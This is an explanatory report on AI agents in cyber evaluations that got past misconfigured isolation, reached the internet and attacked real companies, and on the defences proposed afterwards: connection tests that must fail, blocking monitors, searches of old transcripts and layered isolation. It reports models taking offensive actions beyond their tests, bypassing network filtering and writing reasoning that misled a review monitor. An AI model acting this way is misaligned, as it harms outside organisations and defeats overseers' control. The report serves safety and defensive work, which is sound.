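With the filters off and the network open, the only remaining safeguard was the model's own judgement. Anthropic argued in July that the incidents were more an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew part of this explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

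Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the record of one model, Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company still believes working isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

The research organisation METR is investigating the incidents independently. On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation.

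### Misconfigured, absent or insufficient

Irregular's environments caused similar incidents at other companies. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told it on 29 July about a misconfiguration that had given OpenAI's models internet access. Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, a blog post that cites news reports, says Meta disclosed a case on 5 August and also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. On 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had reached three companies in May. Google said the model had stopped each time and gave this as a reason for not publishing the incidents earlier.

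The total number of incidents is unclear. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. Irregular later described the public disclosures as one underlying issue and gave no count. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with the same cause can still be separate incidents.

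In all these cases, people relied on isolation that was part of the design but was misconfigured. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, chose to give agents live internet access in tests that began on 25 July, so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It listed which systems the agents could attack but did not tell them what they were allowed to do on the internet. Models from two companies then took 19 actions that went beyond the tests. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. The exposure lasted three days instead of months, probably in part because AISI knew the connection was open and was monitoring it.

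In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the models got past the isolation of an environment that OpenAI describes as highly isolated, with network access limited to one narrow purpose. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported another such failure on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network filtering.

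Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A simple connection test immediately detects a misconfigured guard. In AISI's case, the test would only have confirmed what AISI already knew, and in OpenAI's environment it might well have passed, because the barrier blocked ordinary attempts.

### A connection that has to fail

A connection test is a canary for the network. Before each run, testers attempt a harmless connection that the isolation ought to block, and start the run only if the attempt fails. But an attempt can also fail because the test itself is broken, so a sound version has four steps:

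1. From the place where the agent will run, a script contacts an address that the test permits, such as the server that hosts the model. This must succeed, or the script may not be working.
2. From a machine outside the environment, a second script opens a harmless web page that the testers own. This must also succeed, or the page may be down.
3. The first script tries to open the same page from inside. This must fail.
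4. The testers check that their web server has no record of the attempt in step 3. If the network blocked only the reply, the script would report a failure even though its request had reached the internet.

Any other result has to stop the run, including a crash or a missing answer. Without this rule, the check can fail like the 67 checks in Wu's assistant that ran empty code and recorded a pass. Testers can also open the connection on purpose in a spare environment with no agent, to confirm that the check stops the run.

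The drawback of this strictness is that every false failure delays a run. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results, so its staff might be tempted to override a check that often seems wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar case with a different check, in which human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

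Someone outside the team should also confirm the configuration, because the people who built the environment may share a mistaken idea of it. That person needs a written statement of what the agent should be able to reach, and should run the connection test independently. Reading the team's settings is a weaker check, because the settings can look right while the network behaves differently.

When a test needs the internet, testers can list the addresses the agent may use and check that connections to a sample of other addresses fail. This restriction is harder to enforce than having no connection. Anthropic says it will work with outside evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go beyond the test's limits.

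### Checks while the agent is running

The four Anthropic incidents involved runs with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A connection test run only at the start would miss a setting that somebody changes in the twelfth hour. If testers repeat the test every ten minutes, a 34-hour run includes about 200 tests, and a connection that opens partway through goes undetected for about five minutes on average. The tests should run where the agent cannot alter them.

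An agent can do damage in five minutes, so testers also need a monitor that can block individual actions. Anthropic has deployed a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or leave the environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

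Another Anthropic monitor, which reviews records after the fact, including the model's written reasoning, did much worse on one of the incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled it. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But for another model, the monitor flagged only the reasoning, so removing it would have hidden that incident. A connection test avoids this problem because its result does not depend on what the model writes.

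### Searching old records

Once testers know that a guard was broken, they have to find out what happened while it was broken. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search, which an AI agent helped with, missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling records for METR, and found the January incident in the missed transcripts.

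It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cyberattacks. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful test of the search, but a small one. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The searchers also knew what these four looked like, so they may have designed a search that is better at finding these incidents than others.

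The first search went wrong in choosing which runs to examine. The SC Media opinion column *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that an evaluator should be able to tell a client whether its runs used a configuration later found to be faulty. This requires a record of the settings for every run. Network logs would also help because they show which connections machines made, while a transcript of a simulated attack can contain many web addresses that nobody contacted.

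### Which checks are in use

Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules, which it says it also follows. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute was able to resume most of its testing after completing a first round of changes.

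| Check | What organisations say they have adopted | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Before each run | Anthropic requires evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation | A connection test that must fail, as a fixed part of that verification |
| During the run | Anthropic and AISI monitor agents in real time | Repeating the connection test at set intervals |
| If the check cannot run | Anthropic kept some high-risk training environments paused until people could review them | An automatic refusal to start any test |
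| Outside confirmation | AISI had support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in strengthening its security | Confirmation of each configuration by someone outside the team |
| Old records | Anthropic searched its transcripts, and Irregular reviewed the logs of the affected evaluation | A stored record of the settings for every run |

Anthropic's rules also change the prompts, which should instruct a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, whereas a false claim that it has no access gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

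Irregular recommends reviewing each evaluation before every run, partly to catch fictional company names that match real ones. One of its invented targets shared a name with a real domain, and some models attacked the real site, which they could not have reached if the isolation had worked. Woodward points out that repeating the review helps only with matches that arise after the evaluation is designed, and that Irregular does not make clear whether this one did.

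### What a passed connection test leaves untested

A passed test shows that one kind of connection from one machine to one address failed when it was tested. Another machine in the same environment may have different settings, and an internal service that the agent is allowed to use may itself have internet access. Testers can cover more cases by trying several kinds of connection from every machine, but they can only test the cases they think of.

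The network is also only one part of the isolation. An agent with no internet connection could still find a password that somebody left in its files. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of a software company, describes a proposed classification with seven layers: the network boundary, separation between the agent and its host computer, limits on computing resources, access to files, protection of passwords and keys, control over destructive actions, and records of what the agent did.

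The same classification rates how strongly each barrier is enforced, from zero to four. At level one, the barrier works only if the program inside respects it. A simple test script will respect it, so the connection fails and the test passes, but an agent determined to finish its task may bypass it. A passing connection test therefore doesn't show whether the barrier is weak or strong.

Anthropic asks evaluators to look for such weaknesses by having the model itself try to escape before the real test begins. People supervise the attempt closely, the environment has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second one, and the model must stop and report if it succeeds. This is hostile testing, so a failed attempt is limited evidence that the environment is secure. The model may find a way out later, over thousands of longer runs, or a more capable successor may find one that it missed.
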